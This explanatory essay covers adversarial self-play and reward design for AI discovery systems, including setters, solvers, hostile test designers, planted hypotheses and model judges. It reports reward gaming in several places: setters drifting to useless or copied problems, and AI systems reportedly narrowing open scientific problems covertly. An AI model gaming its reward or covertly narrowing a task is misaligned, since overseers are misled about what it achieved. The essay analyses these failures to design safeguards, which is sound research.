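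A "Ranking" agent then runs a tournament, comparing two hypotheses at a time and picking a winner. If both rank highly, it compares them through a simulated debate. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 and gains or loses points after each comparison under the Elo system used in chess. Other agents rewrite the leading hypotheses and add recurring criticisms to every agent's prompts. The system does not train the agents, so none of them is rewarded when a hypothesis loses.

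This kind of criticism can remove a hypothesis that contradicts published findings, repeats an old idea or depends on an impossible step. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) gives the example of a brain-disease drug that can't pass from the blood into the brain. Without search tools, the Reflection agent let through invented ideas that looked novel but were implausible. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the system's computing goes into checking hypotheses.

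But a debate produces no new facts. Both explanations of GRAP2's correlation with IL-2 fit the same data, so whichever one was easier for the model to defend would win. The critics are also limited by gaps in the literature. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system has little access to negative results, so a critic may have no record that somebody has already tried an idea and failed.

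Co-Scientist's ratings of its own output rose steadily as it worked on 203 research goals, but the 2025 paper warns that these ratings may favour features unrelated to accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is good evidence that debate can pick out answers that scientists already know. The evidence on open questions is weaker. Co-Scientist came first when experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, but its average rank was 2.36, close to the 2.5 each system would have averaged if the experts had no preference.

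Laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia show how much the debates left undecided. Experts chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. They then tested three candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, whereas non-leukaemia cells needed 180. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750, and a debate probably could not have settled that the drug was less effective against them than against the non-leukaemia cells.

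### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced asymmetric self-play as a way for an agent to learn about its surroundings without any outside reward. They gave one agent two "minds", called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, for example by walking through a maze and switching off a light, and then stops. Bob has to undo what Alice did or, if the maze resets, reach the same end state. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

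Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

where γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time that Alice left.

Suppose Alice and Bob share 30 steps and γ is 1. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 25 and Alice earns 20. If Alice takes 12 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 18 and Alice earns 6. If Bob matches Alice's time, Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do, which is also useful for Bob to practise.

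Alice can't set an impossible task, because she has to do the task first. This guarantee holds only if the environment resets or Bob can reverse Alice's actions. For simple environments that meet this condition, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at equilibrium Bob takes the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on any task, Alice could earn a reward by setting it. Alice's reward at this equilibrium is therefore zero.

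OpenAI later used the method to train a simulated robot arm. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), Alice moves objects around a table and Bob has to reproduce the final arrangement. Alice gets 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds. It also gets 1 point for a valid goal, which requires moving at least one object and knocking none off the table, and loses 3 points for leaving objects outside the permitted area. When Bob fails, it learns by imitating Alice's moves as well as from its own reward. Although Bob trained only on goals Alice had set, it could then stack blocks and set a table in tests that people had designed separately.

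### Four ways to pay the setter

A language model can write a mathematics problem without solving it first, so the setter no longer has to prove that a task is possible. The reward has to discourage impossible tasks instead. Most such rewards use the *solve rate* s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The main options are:

- **Failure:** 1 − s.
- **Failure, unless nobody succeeds:** 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if s is 0. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this as a common choice.
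- **Middling difficulty:** for example 4s(1 − s), which is 1 when half the attempts succeed and 0 when all or none do.
- **Regret:** a strong solver's score minus a weaker solver's score on the same task.

Regret comes from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their system, PAIRED, a setter builds mazes for two solvers. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the *antagonist* is a second solver on the setter's side. With U standing for a solver's score,

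regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

If the goal is walled off, both solvers score the same and the setter gets no reward. The setter is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes have to get harder as the protagonist improves. A setter rewarded just for the protagonist's failure tends to build mazes with unreachable goals, while mazes built at random rarely contain useful walls. Agents trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with either of these methods.

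Here is what each reward pays for five made-up tasks, where s is the weaker solver's solve rate:

| Task | Weaker solver | Strong solver | 1 − s | 1 − s, or 0 if none succeed | 4s(1 − s) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.40 |
| Hard, needs skill | 10% | 80% | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.36 | **0.70** |
| Hard, needs luck | 10% | 10% | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.36 | 0 |
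| Impossible | 0% | 0% | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only regret tells the two hard tasks apart, because the solve rate of a single solver doesn't show whether a better one would succeed.

The second reward also depends on how many attempts the solver makes, since a task that is merely hard can look impossible. With k attempts, its average value is

1 − s − (1 − s)ᵏ

because the setter loses a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails. With eight attempts this is highest at a solve rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts it is highest at about 6%. A developer who pays for more attempts therefore gets harder tasks without changing the reward.

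Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by subtracting the protagonist's *average* score from the antagonist's *best* score over several attempts. This is reasonable in a fixed maze, where one success proves that a route exists, but it would mislead in a noisy laboratory. If two equally good solvers each succeed half the time by luck and make five attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once 97% of the time, and the regret appears to be 0.47 when it is really zero. A developer working with experiments should compare averages instead.

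### Language models that write their own problems

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on problems it wrote itself. For arithmetic and algebra, nobody supplied the answers, so the solver answered each problem four times and the most common answer counted as correct. The setter earned a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers agreed, and 0 otherwise. For programming, a coding version of the model wrote five tests with each problem, and the setter earned 1 if the solver's program passed some but not all of the tests.

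| Version | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Setter and solver both trained | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |
| Setter never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Solver rewarded only for the right answer format | 82.6% | 55.3% | not tried |

The model clearly improved, but training the setter accounted for little of the gain in mathematics and most of it in programming. The version with an untrained setter came within 1.4 points on multiplication and 3.7 on equations, and the equations test has only 100 questions. In programming, training the setter added 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained, which is only about six more of the 123 test problems. Most of the improvement on equations also appeared when the solver was rewarded only for format. All the results for trained models are the best test scores reached during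 training, which somewhat inflates them.

Majority voting can also reward a shared mistake. In one published example, the solver divided 384 by 104, got about 3.69, and rounded it down to 3 for no good reason. If three of the four attempts had made the same error, training would have reinforced it, and the setter would have earned its full reward for the question. Chen and colleagues recognise this risk. The programming reward has a similar flaw. If one of the setter's five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only four, so the setter earns 1 for its own mistake. With five correct tests, the same program would pass them all and the setter would earn nothing.

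### Problems that were hard but useless

Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof, removes the problem of wrong answers in mathematics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test what happens when self-play runs for much longer than usual. The goal was for a model with 7 billion parameters to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the setter wrote a related but easier problem, which the solver tried eight times. The setter's reward was 1 − s, or zero if every attempt failed or the problem was among the easiest 30%.

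With only this reward, the setter drifted towards artificially complicated problems. Eventually more than 80% of them required proving that one thing *or* another was true, often with many alternatives, compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The problems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these problems and had more to practise on than before, but the practice helped it less with the theorems that mattered.

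The remedy was a third role, the *Guide*. This is another copy of the starting model, and it scores each problem for relevance to the unproved theorem and for clarity. The setter's reward becomes

(1 − s) × Guide's score

with the same exclusions as before. Problems then stayed about as long and as simple as the original theorems.

Bailey and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that the version with the Guide would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems and the version without it 65.5%. They treat differences below 1.1 points as uncertain, so the benefit is probably real but small, considering how strange the problems had become. Showing the setter an unproved theorem seems to have mattered more. A version with neither the theorem nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it too produced many difficult problems. A version whose setter never learned did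 better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than both versions with trained setters that saw the theorems, because its problems soon became too easy for the solver.

The full system, with the Guide, proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It also eventually proved more of the full set of theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts each, but this is weaker evidence because the system's smaller model had trained on those same theorems for many rounds.

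Bailey and colleagues set the Guide's standards by running a long trial, looking at the bad problems and instructing it to score such problems lower. The Guide doesn't learn during training, so a setter could still find a kind of useless problem that nobody had anticipated. The solver's behavior can also deprive the setter of reward. Under a different training method, the solver came to give nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem, which pushed most solve rates to 0 or 1 and left the setter with almost nothing to learn from.

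### Paying for what the solver learns

Two problems with the same solve rate can teach very different things. A direct way to measure the difference is to train a copy of the solver on some new problems and see whether it gets better at a fixed set of others. An earlier method, SOAR, does this, but it needs many extra training runs. *CompassPlay* estimates the benefit instead. It takes a worked solution to the new problem and calculates g, the *gradient*, which describes how the solver's error on that solution changes as its parameters change. It does the same for a set of reference problems to get g_ref, then pays the setter

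reward = (g · g_ref) ÷ (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if practising the new problem would push the solver in exactly the direction given by the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Problems that the solver always or never solves don't qualify for this reward.

In a test of CompassPlay on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the setter wrote only programming tasks, while the reference set was 32 mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 58.4% on programming and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% when the setter was rewarded for difficulty. The mathematics result is uncertain, because CompassPlay's three runs varied by about as much as the gain. CompassPlay also used a third more computing. With equal computing, its lead was about 1 point on programming and 0.7 on mathematics.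 Rewarding difficulty did not improve mathematics accuracy in this experiment, since a single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0%.

When the method moved to Lean, the setter began copying theorems. The reference for each new problem was the proof of a theorem in the setter's prompt, so the easiest way to match it was to repeat that theorem under another name. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed brought this below 0.5%. With that correction, CompassPlay reached the difficulty reward's final result with 40% fewer hours of computing. After equal numbers of rounds, though, the two were close, with 2,031 theorems proved against 2,010, and each was run only once.

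### A false hypothesis ought to fail

All of these systems train the solver to fail less often, which makes sense when the maze has a route or the theorem has a proof. But a false hypothesis ought to fail, and a proposer that keeps reworking one until it passes has made things worse. Bailey and colleagues can safely count a theorem as proved if one attempt in thousands succeeds, because Lean doesn't accept false proofs. But if an experiment has a 5% false-positive rate, a false hypothesis has a 34% chance of passing at least once in eight independent tries.

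In discovery, a developer therefore can't aim for a high or low pass rate, because the right rate depends on how many of the hypotheses are true, which the tests are meant to determine.

Suppose a test designer earned these rewards for testing hypotheses, with s now meaning the share that pass. A proposer submits hypotheses in batches of eight, and 30% of its hypotheses are true. For regret, a stronger proposer submits hypotheses of which 60% are true. The tests are those from the prosecutor's example, the impossible test, and a lottery that passes 30% of hypotheses at random.

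| Test | Hypotheses that pass | 1 − s | 1 − s, or 0 if none in the batch pass | 4s(1 − s) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Weak | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.96** | 0.17 |
| Fair | 30.5% | 0.70 | **0.64** | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Perfect | 30% | 0.70 | **0.64** | 0.84 | **0.30** |
| Lottery | 30% | 0.70 | **0.64** | 0.84 | 0 |
| Impossible | 1% | **0.99** | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 |

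Rewarding failure favours the impossible test, as before. Giving no reward when a whole batch fails mostly removes that incentive, but in a batch of several hundred, a few hypotheses would pass by fluke and the impossible test would again earn the most. Rewarding middling difficulty favours the weak test over the perfect one, and a coin toss would earn the maximum of 1. The all-or-nothing reward that Chen and colleagues used would go to any test that some hypotheses in the batch passed and others failed. None of these rewards can separate the perfect test from the lottery, because they depend only on how many hypotheses pass, not on which ones.

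Regret does separate them. If a share q₁ of the stronger proposer's hypotheses are true and a share q₂ of the weaker one's, the difference in their pass rates works out as

regret = (q₁ − q₂) × (power − false-positive rate)

The test designer can't change the first factor, so it gets the most reward by maximizing the second, which is what a good test does. It gets no reward for the trivial test, the lottery or the impossible test.

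Using regret requires knowing which proposer is stronger. In a maze this is easy, because the better solver is the one that reaches the goal. But passing more tests doesn't necessarily make a proposer better. Its hypotheses might just be vaguer, and regret would then reward tests that let vague hypotheses through. PAIRED's antagonist would be a poor choice for the stronger proposer, since it shares the setter's objective and would learn to pass the setter's tests in any way that worked.

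A developer could instead use two groups of settled hypotheses, one true and one false. For IL-2, the first could cover genes that Schmidt and colleagues confirmed in their follow-up experiments, and the second could cover genes that had no effect. The test designer's reward would be the first group's pass rate minus the second's, which directly estimates power minus false-positive rate. This would work only for a test that applies to many genes in the same way, and only if the designer couldn't recognise the settled cases. Nobody in these studies has tried it.

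CompassPlay's reward would also need settled cases as its reference set. It would favour tests whose results push the proposer in the same direction as findings scientists already accept, so an experiment that overturned one of those findings could earn a negative reward. The setter copied theorems, which suggests that the reward might most favour repeating an experiment from the reference set.

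## Test designers that defeat hypotheses with unfair or infeasible tests

A test designer rewarded whenever a hypothesis fails can look for real errors, but it can also choose a test that even a true hypothesis would fail. A judge would probably notice an impossible test, which is the extreme case. A more realistic hostile designer would choose a test that looks like ordinary science but has very little statistical power.

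Suppose a hypothesis again has a prior probability of 0.3, and the designer picks a test with a power of 0.1 and the usual false-positive rate of 0.05. A true hypothesis then fails 90% of the time and a false one fails 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a failure = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.90 ÷ 0.95) = 0.41

which is a probability of 0.29. Here is how this test compares with the fair one:

| Test | Power | False-positive rate | Hypotheses that fail | Belief after a failure | Belief after a pass | Expected information gain (bits) |
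|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 69.5% | 0.04 | 0.885 | 0.55 |
| Hostile | 0.10 | 0.05 | 93.5% | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.006 |

The designer's hostile test defeats nearly every hypothesis but provides almost no evidence about which ones are true. It would take 42 consecutive failures on the hostile test to lower belief in a hypothesis as much as one failure on the fair test. A judge who knew the hostile test's power would barely change their belief after a failure. But a judge who treated every failure as a refutation would reject 27 of every 30 true hypotheses, and would be right slightly less often than one who rejected every hypothesis without testing it.

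### Five ways to defeat a true hypothesis

The most direct way for a test designer to defeat a hypothesis is to demand a test that nobody can run. Defenders of tobacco long objected that the link between smoking and lung cancer was only statistical, but the experiment that would have answered them, randomly assigning people to smoke for decades, would have been unethical.

An infeasible test directly hurts a hypothesis if the system counts a missing result as a bad one. POPPER halves the running total when a test can't run, which would give a hostile designer an easy way to block true hypotheses. With a limit of five tests, two that never ran would leave the total at 0.25, and the other three would have to multiply it by 40 to reach the required 10. If those three all gave the same p-value, it would have to be about 0.02, compared with 0.10 if all five tests ran.

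A test designer can also defeat a hypothesis by running a test too small or too crude to detect the predicted effect. If the earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. Tycho Brahe looked for this shift in the sixteenth century, found none, and counted that against Copernicus's theory. His instruments were accurate to about a sixtieth of a degree, and even the nearest star shifts by less than a thirtieth of that. Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift in 1838.

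In a modern laboratory, the usual fault in a test is too few samples. Suppose switching on VAV1 raises IL-2 by a quarter of the standard deviation between dishes. With four dishes in each group, a one-sided 5% test has roughly a 10% chance of detecting the increase. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 dishes in each group. The agent that Fa and Culjak told to find no link between vitamin D and depression succeeded partly by using too few samples.

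A designer can also test a hypothesis outside the range it was meant for. According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. This holds well for thin gases, but a designer who compressed carbon dioxide at 20 °C would see the law fail badly at about 57 atmospheres, where the gas turns into a liquid. The VAV1 experiment on resting cells has the same fault if the hypothesis was only about stimulated cells.

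A test designer can also defeat a true hypothesis by choosing an outcome dominated by noise. A diet that burns 70 grams of fat a day is effective, but body weight can vary by a kilogram from one day to the next with food and water. Weighing each person once before the diet and once the next day would give a nearly random result. The designer could have chosen weight after three months, when the same diet would have removed about six kilograms.

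The last method is to change the standard once the result is in. Some opponents of evolution have asked for a fossil linking two groups of animals and, when palaeontologists produced one, asked for two more to fill the gaps on either side of it. A designer that can always demand another test will eventually win, because even a true hypothesis has less than a 10% chance of passing the fair test 22 times in a row. This method works only if the judge considers just the latest result. A judge that counts every result should raise its belief from 0.3 to 0.94 after two passes and one failure on the fair test, whatever the designer says about the failure.

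Preregistration prevents only this last method. The other four don't even require bad intent, since Brahe was as careful an observer as anyone alive.

### When every hypothesis fails

Tests that are too hard also damage training. If a proposer submits eight hypotheses and all eight fail, they all receive the same reward, so training can't reinforce the one that was nearly right. This is called *disengagement*, a state in which one side always wins and the results no longer rank the other side's candidates.

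A test designer can set unfair tests without being hostile. The estimation-exploration algorithm, which evolves models and tests together, looks for the test on which its best models disagree most. *‘Managed Challenge’ Alleviates Disengagement in Co-evolutionary System Identification* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) explains why this can backfire. The models may disagree because the test is too hard for all of them. Their predictions are then all badly wrong, so the result gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one model to another.

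In *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification* (2005), Zykov, Bongard and Lipson saw this happen with a simulated double pendulum, where one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion is chaotic. Their linear models could only approximate that motion. Over eight cycles, the models' error on the tests collected so far rose sharply, while their accuracy on unseen tests didn't improve.

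### Storing hard tests for later

Bongard and Lipson's remedy was a *test bank*, which holds results that the models can't yet explain. It works like this:

1. Evolve the models on the current set of tests until the best model's error falls to a threshold, ε, or stops improving.
2. If the error is still above ε, move the newest test and its result into the bank.
3. Add each banked test to the current set in turn. If the best model's error is then below 2ε, return that test to the set permanently and go back to step 1.
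4. If no banked test qualifies, evolve a new test on which the ten best models disagree, run it on the real system, and go back to step 1.

A test that comes out of the bank also saves an experiment, because its result is already known.

The system to identify was a pair of equations describing how two quantities change over time. Each test set the quantities' starting values and recorded how they changed over the next two seconds. One task was to find five numbers in the equations given their correct form, and the other was to find the equations given the numbers. For each task, Bongard and Lipson ran four versions of the algorithm 60 times each, using either random or evolved tests, with or without a bank.

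On the second task, the version with evolved tests and a bank found significantly more accurate models than the other three versions and used fewer experiments. In one typical run it recovered the equations exactly. It also used the fewest experiments on the first task. Its models there were more accurate than those from random testing, but its advantage over evolved tests without a bank was uncertain because results without the bank varied widely. The bank mattered most for evolved tests because they were often difficult, while random tests were mostly easy and fewer of them were stored.

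These results come from one simulated system without measurement noise, and they depend on the threshold ε. If ε is too low, every test goes into the bank and the models learn little. Bongard and Lipson had no systematic way of choosing ε.

Zykov and colleagues describe a more active version. After a failed round, the algorithm restores its previous models, saves the difficult test for later, and looks for another that causes half as much disagreement among the models. To check that disagreement predicts difficulty, they took models trained on one test and tried 500 random second tests on them. The more the models disagreed about a test, the larger their error tended to be after training on it. A developer could use this to identify the hardest tests before running them and postpone them.

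For a discovery agent, a bank would also help contain unfair tests. A result that was mostly noise would probably stay in the bank, where it couldn't count against any hypothesis, because no good hypothesis would explain it. But the bank would also keep the most important evidence against a wrong theory from counting. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, but nobody properly explained the difference until Einstein in 1915. A test bank would have kept that result out of the score for those 56 years. The judge should therefore see what is in the bank, especially results that have been there a long time.

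### Paying designers to win less often

Another approach is to change what the designer wants. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), compare the two sides to parasites and hosts. A natural parasite that kills its host too quickly may not survive to reproduce, so it can pay to be less virulent. They gave each parasite, which corresponds to a test designer, this score:

fitness = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

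Here x is the designer's number of wins divided by the number for the most successful current designer, and λ sets the target. The score can also be written as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so it is highest when x equals λ and falls on either side.

| Wins, compared with the best current designer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | **1** | 0.89 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.94 | **1** | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | **1** |
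| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

If the best designer always wins, then with λ at 0.75 it scores 0.89, while one that wins three quarters as often scores 1.

Cartlidge and Bullock tried this on a toy problem in which two populations, hosts and parasites, evolved strings of 100 zeros and ones, and the string with more ones won. The parasites had an advantage because their mutations produced a one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the hosts. In a typical run with λ at 1, the populations disengaged for about 250 generations, and both fell back to roughly the number of ones that mutation alone would produce. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run but switched λ to 0.75 just before the disengagement, the populations stayed engaged. With λ at 0.75 from the start, they stayed engaged throughout and kept improving.

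If λ is too low, the parasites don't challenge the hosts enough, and both sides tend to stagnate well short of the best solution. Below 0.5, the score would reward parasites for cooperating with the hosts. The right value depends on the size of the parasites' advantage, which changes during a run, and Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust λ automatically.

For the tests with a prior of 0.3, the formula removes the reward for extreme hostility. If the most successful designer uses the impossible test, that designer scores 0.89, while the hostile test scores 0.93 and the fair test just under 1. But like the rewards based on solve rates, the formula doesn't distinguish the fair test from a lottery that rejects 70% of hypotheses at random. It also doesn't help once every designer always wins, because they all have the same x.

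### Checking a test before it counts

A *feasibility gate* is a check that a proposed test can be run and can give an informative result. A test that fails the gate gets the designer no credit and can't count against the hypothesis. AutoCog's simulation check is a lenient feasibility gate.

Demanding 80% power would exclude the four-dish experiment on VAV1. However, a designer could still meet this requirement by assuming a large effect, since power depends on effect size. Using 13 dishes in each group would give about 80% power if VAV1 raised IL-2 by one standard deviation, but only about 16% if the true effect were a quarter of that.

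The proposer should therefore name the smallest effect its hypothesis predicts before it sees the test. But the proposer can then cheat by predicting an effect too small to test. Detecting an effect of a twentieth of a standard deviation with 80% power takes almost 5,000 dishes in each group, so no affordable test would pass the gate. A hypothesis that nobody can afford to test should not count as refuted, but it shouldn't earn a reward either.

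Before the designer starts work, the proposer writes a *stated scope*, which lists the conditions under which the hypothesis should hold, such as the type of cell, how the laboratory stimulates it and when it measures IL-2. The designer can choose any conditions within that scope, and a failure outside it doesn't count against the hypothesis.

Proposers can abuse this by making the scope so narrow that it covers little beyond cases they have already seen. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that nine AI systems attempted 15 open scientific problems in a Carnegie Mellon University experiment and covertly narrowed the problem in 21 cases. Fixing the scope in advance would make such changes visible, and rewarding broader hypotheses more would discourage proposers from starting with a narrow scope.

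A broad scope allows hostile tests, though. "Stimulated human T cells" includes cells treated with ciclosporin, a transplant drug that stops T cells from making IL-2. A designer could add the drug, observe no IL-2 and claim to have refuted the hypothesis within its stated scope. Proposers can't list every exception, so somebody has to decide whether a test fits what the proposer meant.

### Planting hypotheses known to be true

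A developer can directly measure how often the designer's tests reject true hypotheses by mixing hypotheses known to be true into the ones it tests. If the known ones keep failing, the tests are faulty.

Physicists did something similar in September 2010, when a small team secretly added a fake signal to the data from LIGO and Virgo, detectors built to find gravitational waves. The other scientists found it, analysed it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that the signal was fake. This showed that their methods could detect a real signal of that kind.

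Planted hypotheses can also change a designer's incentives. Suppose one in ten hypotheses is a plant. The designer earns 1 point whenever an ordinary hypothesis fails and loses 5 whenever a plant does. Its average reward per hypothesis would be:

| Test | No plants | One plant in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Fair | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Perfect | 0.70 | **0.63** |
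| Lottery that passes 30% | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Hostile | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Impossible | **0.99** | 0.40 |

The designer now does best with the perfect test and next best with the fair one. The fair test beats the other imperfect tests for any penalty between 3 and about 26 points.

Even a few planted true hypotheses would reveal a very hostile designer, because out of ten, on average, about nine would pass the fair test and one would pass the hostile test. Subtler hostility is harder to distinguish from bad luck. If a developer investigated whenever at least three of ten planted hypotheses failed, it would catch a designer whose tests had 0.6 power about 83% of the time and wrongly suspect the fair designer about 7% of the time.

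The main weakness is that the designer may recognise the planted hypotheses. A language model that has read that ZAP70 regulates IL-2 could test that hypothesis fairly and unfamiliar ones unfairly. Planted hypotheses should therefore come from unpublished results, or the designer should have to apply the same protocol to every hypothesis in a batch.

Well-established findings also tend to involve large effects. If the plants had effects of one standard deviation and the new hypotheses had effects a quarter as large, the experiment with 13 dishes in each group would pass about 80% of the plants but only 16% of the new hypotheses that were true. The designer would look fair even if it had chosen that sample size to make the new hypotheses fail. The plants therefore need to be about as hard to confirm as the hypotheses they are mixed with.

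### Charging for inconclusive tests

A developer could also allow three verdicts instead of two. A hypothesis would fail a test only if the result excluded the smallest effect the proposer had predicted. If the result neither supported the hypothesis nor excluded that effect, the test would be inconclusive, and the designer would earn no reward and be penalized for the resources the experiment used.

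For VAV1, with four dishes in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero is then compatible with the predicted effect of 0.25, so the test is inconclusive. With 200 dishes in each group, the interval extends only 0.2 either side, which excludes 0.25, so the same estimate would count as a failure. The hostile designer would therefore pay for most of its small experiments.

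This seems better than a gate alone because it uses the precision the experiment achieved, whereas a gate relies on a forecast of it. It still doesn't catch every unfair test, because the experiment with ciclosporin could give a very precise estimate of zero.

The charge also gives honest designers a reason to avoid difficult questions, where even a good experiment may be inconclusive. A proposer could also exploit it by predicting effects so small that the designer uses up its budget looking for them. Splitting the charge between the two agents when the predicted effect is very small would give the proposer less reason to do this.

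If the developer bases the charge on how much the result changes belief in the hypothesis, the designer also has an incentive to exaggerate its test's power. A designer that claimed a power of 0.9 for the hostile test would make a failure appear to cut belief from 0.3 to 0.04, when the correct figure is 0.29. Planted hypotheses would help because they provide an estimate of power that doesn't come from the designer.

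### Appealing to a judge

The remaining disputes, such as whether adding ciclosporin was reasonable, need judgment. Either side could appeal to a person or a model before the test runs. A model would be quicker and cheaper, but there is only weak evidence that models are good at this kind of judgment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models performed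 close to chance.

The models near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models could easily be noise.

A party that knew a model judge's biases could write its appeal to exploit them. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

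Human judges aren't reliable without some help either. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments held with strong confidence after discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used few tokens and had no web search. The criticism is fair, since more reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' opinions of overall quality, not the ability to spot an unfair test.

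Models look much better when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much compute their experiments needed to reach a given score. A separate agent wrote the code, so the comparison mainly tested how well the models chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks differ, but together they suggest that a test designer could be considerably more skilled than a model that judges its proposals on paper. When a simulation or a small pilot experiment can settle a dispute, running it is probably safer than asking for an opinion.

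A judge may also do worse when it has more rules to apply. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether an AI's answer broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then as part of a larger set. In one case, the answer encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked the whole set. Models were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and inconsistency grew with its size. A judge with many fairness rules might therefore let through a test that it would reject under the one relevant rule. Telling the models to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, while clearer rules and extra training did. A developer could also have the judge check each rule separately.

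In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, GPT-6 Astra judged the finished work. According to Inc. Russia, scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality in roughly two thirds of cases. At that rate of agreement, either side might gain by appealing every decision it disliked, so the loser of an appeal should probably face a penalty.

### When harsh tests are worth having

Harsh tests are valuable when they are hard for false hypotheses to pass. A hypothesis that survives such a test deserves more confidence than one that has faced only friendly tests, and a designer forced to be fair may become too gentle. But the hostile test is hard for true hypotheses to pass, and false ones pass it exactly as often as they pass the fair test.

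Particle physicists normally announce a new particle only if background noise would produce such a strong signal no more than about once in 3.5 million tries. But they also built an accelerator and ran it long enough that the Higgs boson, if it existed, had a good chance of meeting this strict standard, which it did in 2012. Their test had both a very low false-positive rate and high power.

Low power can be acceptable too, if true hypotheses are plentiful and follow-up work is expensive. Imagine 10,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work:

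| Test | Power | False-positive rate | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Harsh | 0.10 | 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Hostile | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 495 | 2% |

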